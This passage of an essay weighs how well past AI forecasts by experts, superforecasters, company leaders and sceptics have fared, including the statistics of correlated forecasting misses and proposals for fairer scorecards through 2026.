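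In the predictions from 2018 to 2024, the team did better on technology than on politics and money. Counting partly correct predictions as half right, it scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions apiece.

The team says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. That counted as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked that as a miss in 2024, and companies passed the figure soon afterwards. The prediction was still far closer to the truth than the tournament forecast of at most $180 million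 in 2030.

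## What the record says about the next forecast

In recent years, most people who forecast AI test scores expected them to rise more slowly than they did. Proponents of rapid progress conclude that forecasters should now move their dates earlier. Sceptics point to failed predictions, mostly by company leaders and people who fear a catastrophe, and conclude that the next alarming date will be wrong too. Both sides use past errors to predict future ones, which works only if the causes of those errors remain.

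### Have forecasters already corrected?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the misses as a years-long pattern. Forecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's 2021 contest and, despite that surprise, underestimated it again in his contest for 2023. But Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close, so at least one forecaster had corrected for the earlier error.

Some forecasters overcorrected. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the AI Digest survey was still open. On the FrontierMath question, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025, so a reader who moves his current dates earlier because almost everyone was too slow in the past would be correcting the same error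 twice.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably hadn't corrected their forecasts enough by the spring of 2026. The institute had asked them in 2025 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Nine months later their average rating had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' had risen from 7.50 to 7.89. In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. OpenAI's models had already reached eight hours that autumn, according to Naam's conversion from capability indexes. So the advice to expect higher test scores sooner was good for most panelists in May 2026.

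Such advice can go out of date quickly. Forecasters in the 1960s should have predicted dates decades later than they did. When Alexander graded AI researchers' forecasts from 2016, he concluded that overall they had got progress "just right". Someone who relied on that result would have left the 2022 forecasts unchanged, but all nine milestones that Alexander could grade from the 2022 survey came earlier than forecast.

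### How many misses is a dozen misses?

A long list of misses also looks like more evidence than it is, because the misses overlap. Suppose that each of $n$ forecasting errors has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative:

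$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For 12 misses correlated at 0.8, this is $12/9.8$, or about 1.2.

| Number of misses | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However long the list gets, $m$ never exceeds $1/\rho$. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for estimates in general and found that even modest-looking dependence can make a large difference.

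Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI forecasts, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But a high value is plausible for mathematics and programming benchmarks, because reasoning models raised nearly all of those scores at about the same time.

The effective number of independent misses, $m$, affects how far a forecaster should move the next forecast. Suppose AI reached a set of scores one year earlier than people expected, on average, and the forecaster had previously thought that the group's bias could go either way and was probably about as large as the random error in a single forecast. The best estimate of the bias is then the average miss multiplied by $m/(m+1)$. This would justify moving the next forecast 11 months earlier if there were twelve independent misses, but only between six and seven months earlier if the twelve counted as 1.2.

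A miss with an unrelated cause would raise the effective number by one, while adding more mathematics benchmarks, however many, could raise it only from 1.22 to 1.25. Revenue is the most obvious candidate for such a miss because forecasters underestimated it too, but better models also bring in more revenue, so the causes partly overlap.

The formula treats the shared part of the errors as bad luck that may not recur, which is sometimes wrong. Todd is no longer uncertain about whether the faster trend would last, but his old habit of treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress would make anyone's forecasts too slow on every new benchmark until they dropped it. If a group still has such a habit, its next forecast needs nearly the full correction, even if all 12 misses come from one cause.

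### Does accuracy carry over to the long run?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, pointed out that many of its milestones were forecast to be reached within ten years, and that the results would show how reliable individual experts were. But experts who were right about poker may not be right about human-level AI.

For the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

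This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but scores on these questions have a correlation of only 0.4 with skill. The tournament would then show a correlation of about $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a correlation under about 0.15 would not be statistically significant. So the result gives no reason to prefer the risk estimates of the people who did best, but the tournament could easily have missed a real link.

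Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's four AI questions, which some people take to show that expertise beats general forecasting skill on AI. Perhaps, though, experts expect more than other people from the technology in their own field, which helped them on AI and hurt them on carbon capture. They also expected more than superforecasters from green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

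The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. An affirmation would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but the more likely outcome, that he doesn't affirm it, would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence about which group forecasts better.

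In the AI Digest survey, accuracy didn't even carry over from one kind of question to another. Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. (Each benchmark is still a single event, however many people forecast it, so the 81% comes from five correlated tests.)

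People who agree about next year's scores can also disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who differ mainly about how much benchmarks show. A LessWrong post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, is closer to Erdil's position and compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. People built canoes before spaceships, but knowing when they built the first canoe wouldn't have helped anyone predict when they would build the first spaceship. The post adds that benchmarks require testers to say exactly what would count as a solution, and that problems are usually easier when testers can do this.

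The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute the post's argument, because the post makes an exception for famous open problems, which are hard but where everyone knows what a solution would look like. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with the argument, since people judge the results. Still, clients write the briefs for those projects knowing roughly what they want, and nobody could write such a brief for an unknown breakthrough.

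### Have the alarmed forecasters been wrong?

In March 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing military uses of AI. The essayist Casey Mock argued that years of warnings about all-powerful AI had made officials want to control it. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces long passages from Mock's essay. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes Mock's claim that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus adds that people who predicted imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and made them richer.

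The political argument may well be right even if the forecasts didn't fail, because officials would want control of the technology at least as much if the forecasts were accurate. The passages Marcus quotes contain no dated forecasts, so they can't be used to test the claim about accuracy.

People from the same circles have made forecasts with specific dates, and many were good. Cotra and Peter Wildeford both finished near the top of the AI Digest survey. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, adds Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*. It projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the real figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Mock could reply that these forecasts concern scores and spending, while the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened. That's true, but the main predictions of *AI 2027* aren't due yet.

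Matthews's own conclusion has the opposite problem, because he is choosing which community to trust after seeing that it was right. In 2015 he wrote an article criticising the effective altruism movement's interest in AI risk. He now works for Coefficient Giving, and says he was plainly wrong and trusts this community's predictions much more. But if 20 groups of futurists each had a 5% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one would be right is 64%. Matthews calls his rule a "blunt heuristic" and names one group that did badly, the Extropians. The community's forecasts for 2025 are better evidence because people wrote them down beforehand, though they covered only one year. Matthews is more cautious about the wilder forecasts of AI's consequences. He no longer dismisses predictions of 30% annual growth outright, but he is still extremely sceptical of them.

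Marcus has made more specific claims than the ones he quotes from Mock. In the summer of 2025 he listed things language models did badly, such as following the rules of chess, planning, causal reasoning and judging how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He thought it absurd to expect all of these problems to be solved within 24 to 36 months (by mid-2027 to mid-2028). This is a rather safe prediction, because it comes true if even one of the problems remains.

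In the same passage, he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything except menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. Little more than a year later, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. He was describing the evidence at the time, so this isn't a failed forecast, but a reader who expected those limits to last would have been badly surprised.

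### Do motives matter?

Company leaders benefit from making exciting predictions, which is a reason to discount what they predict, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose a company leader would predict AGI within two years 90% of the time if it was that close, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A listener who thought AGI that soon was 30% likely should raise that to 39% after hearing the prediction. If a disinterested expert would also make the prediction 90% of the time if AGI was that close, but only 10% of the time if it wasn't, hearing it from the expert should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 79%.

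Knowing a forecaster's motive adds very little once someone has scored the forecast. By Todd's account, company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while superforecasters, who had no product to sell, missed by more. Trusting the forecasters with the least to gain would have misled a reader about test scores, but it would have been more useful for judging some of the company leaders' boldest predictions, such as Musk's date for AI smarter than any human.

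Sceptics have motives too. The magazine The Argument complains about analyses that start from hating AI and conclude that it won't matter economically. Someone who has predicted failure for years has a reputation to defend, and someone who wants a slowdown has a reason to make the danger sound close. Motives are so easy to find for any forecast that they rarely help in choosing between two forecasts.

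### Changes of mind in 2026

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that cautious people should no longer assume that human-level AI is far away. He says that short timelines depended on hunches and fragile chains of reasoning ten years ago, but are now supported by measured trends, especially revenue, which shows what customers will pay for. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects those trends to break.

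Yarrow Bouchard replies that a trend without a causal explanation is not evidence. Profitable but narrow AI or an investment bubble could account for the revenue. Bouchard also notes that two of the four kinds of evidence Schubert discusses, the biological anchors and the expert surveys, don't support the claim in his title.

Schubert's argument needs less extrapolation than this suggests. Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion would have to grow by 47% a year to reach $3 trillion, roughly a tenth of the present US economy, within ten years. That is a tiny fraction of its recent growth rate, so AI could become a very large industry even if growth slowed dramatically. But Bouchard is right that a very large industry isn't the same as AGI, and revenue figures can't show whether customers are paying for AGI.

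Another LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, shows a clearer change of mind. Written soon after METR published its chart, it argued that the chart had few points, that extending it didn't give AGI by 2030, and that the case for AI speeding up its own development was circular. In a 2026 note at the top, the author says it looks like the post was wrong.

The author had said in the comments that new insights from language models would be the main evidence for AGI before 2030, and that METR's results holding up would also count. Both happened, but in the note the author doesn't say which of the post's claims they have given up, and some still hold. AGI, which the author defines as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, hasn't arrived, and the author's median date for it was between 2030 and 2040.

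In the same comments, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* said that METR's chart had moved their date for AGI slightly later. The sceptic had called the chart one of the few things in two years to move theirs earlier. The same evidence brought the two forecasts closer together, as it should when people start far apart.

Nearly all such conversions respond to the same few events, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Some may not be conversions at all. In a comment on Schubert's post, Ben West credits sceptics with mostly changing their minds, or at least with claiming they never believed in long timelines.

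### What a fair comparison needs

Anyone can build a scorecard that favours one side. The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath show that it expected far too little progress, and a list of dates predicted by Musk, Altman and Amodei shows that they expected too much. Both lists are accurate, but each compiler either chose the questions after seeing how they turned out or chose people who were already known to err in one direction.

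Vague wording leaves even more to the scorekeeper's judgment. A LessWrong collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose's belief that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Graders could disagree about whether that counts as a company's claim or only as his own opinion. No event could confirm or refute another statement in the collection, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines.

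Both proponents and sceptics change their definitions. A proponent who promised a system that can do everything people can do may settle for one that does most office tasks. A sceptic who said that AI couldn't reason may later say that it can't reason reliably, or that solving a well-specified problem was never real reasoning. The new standard is often sensible, but it should apply to the next forecast, and the old forecast should still count as a miss.

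Forecasters can prevent much of this by writing everything down first. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. The forecast is clear enough to grade, but nobody from a rival camp has committed to a different answer.

Both camps need to answer the same questions. Their answers can be informative even before the results are known, as *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) shows. Carlini's quiz asked readers for 90% ranges on how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest. The ranges were so scattered that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. He found the same overconfidence among people who expected AGI soon and people who didn't.

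The questions should cover consequences as well as test scores. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert describes, economists considered a scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly up to 2030 and outperforms top humans in research and coding. They still expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% today. Schubert suspects that they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. Proponents who agree with him could publish their own figures for 2030 next to the economists', which people could check 20 years sooner than forecasts for 2050.

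Each side should also say what would change its mind. Marcus could attach a pass mark and a probability to every item on his list, so that he gains credit for weaknesses that persist and loses it for those that are fixed. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the estimated 80% time horizon was still only about 16 minutes in October 2026. Proponents could say now how long it would have to stay below an hour before they postponed their predicted dates for automated research.
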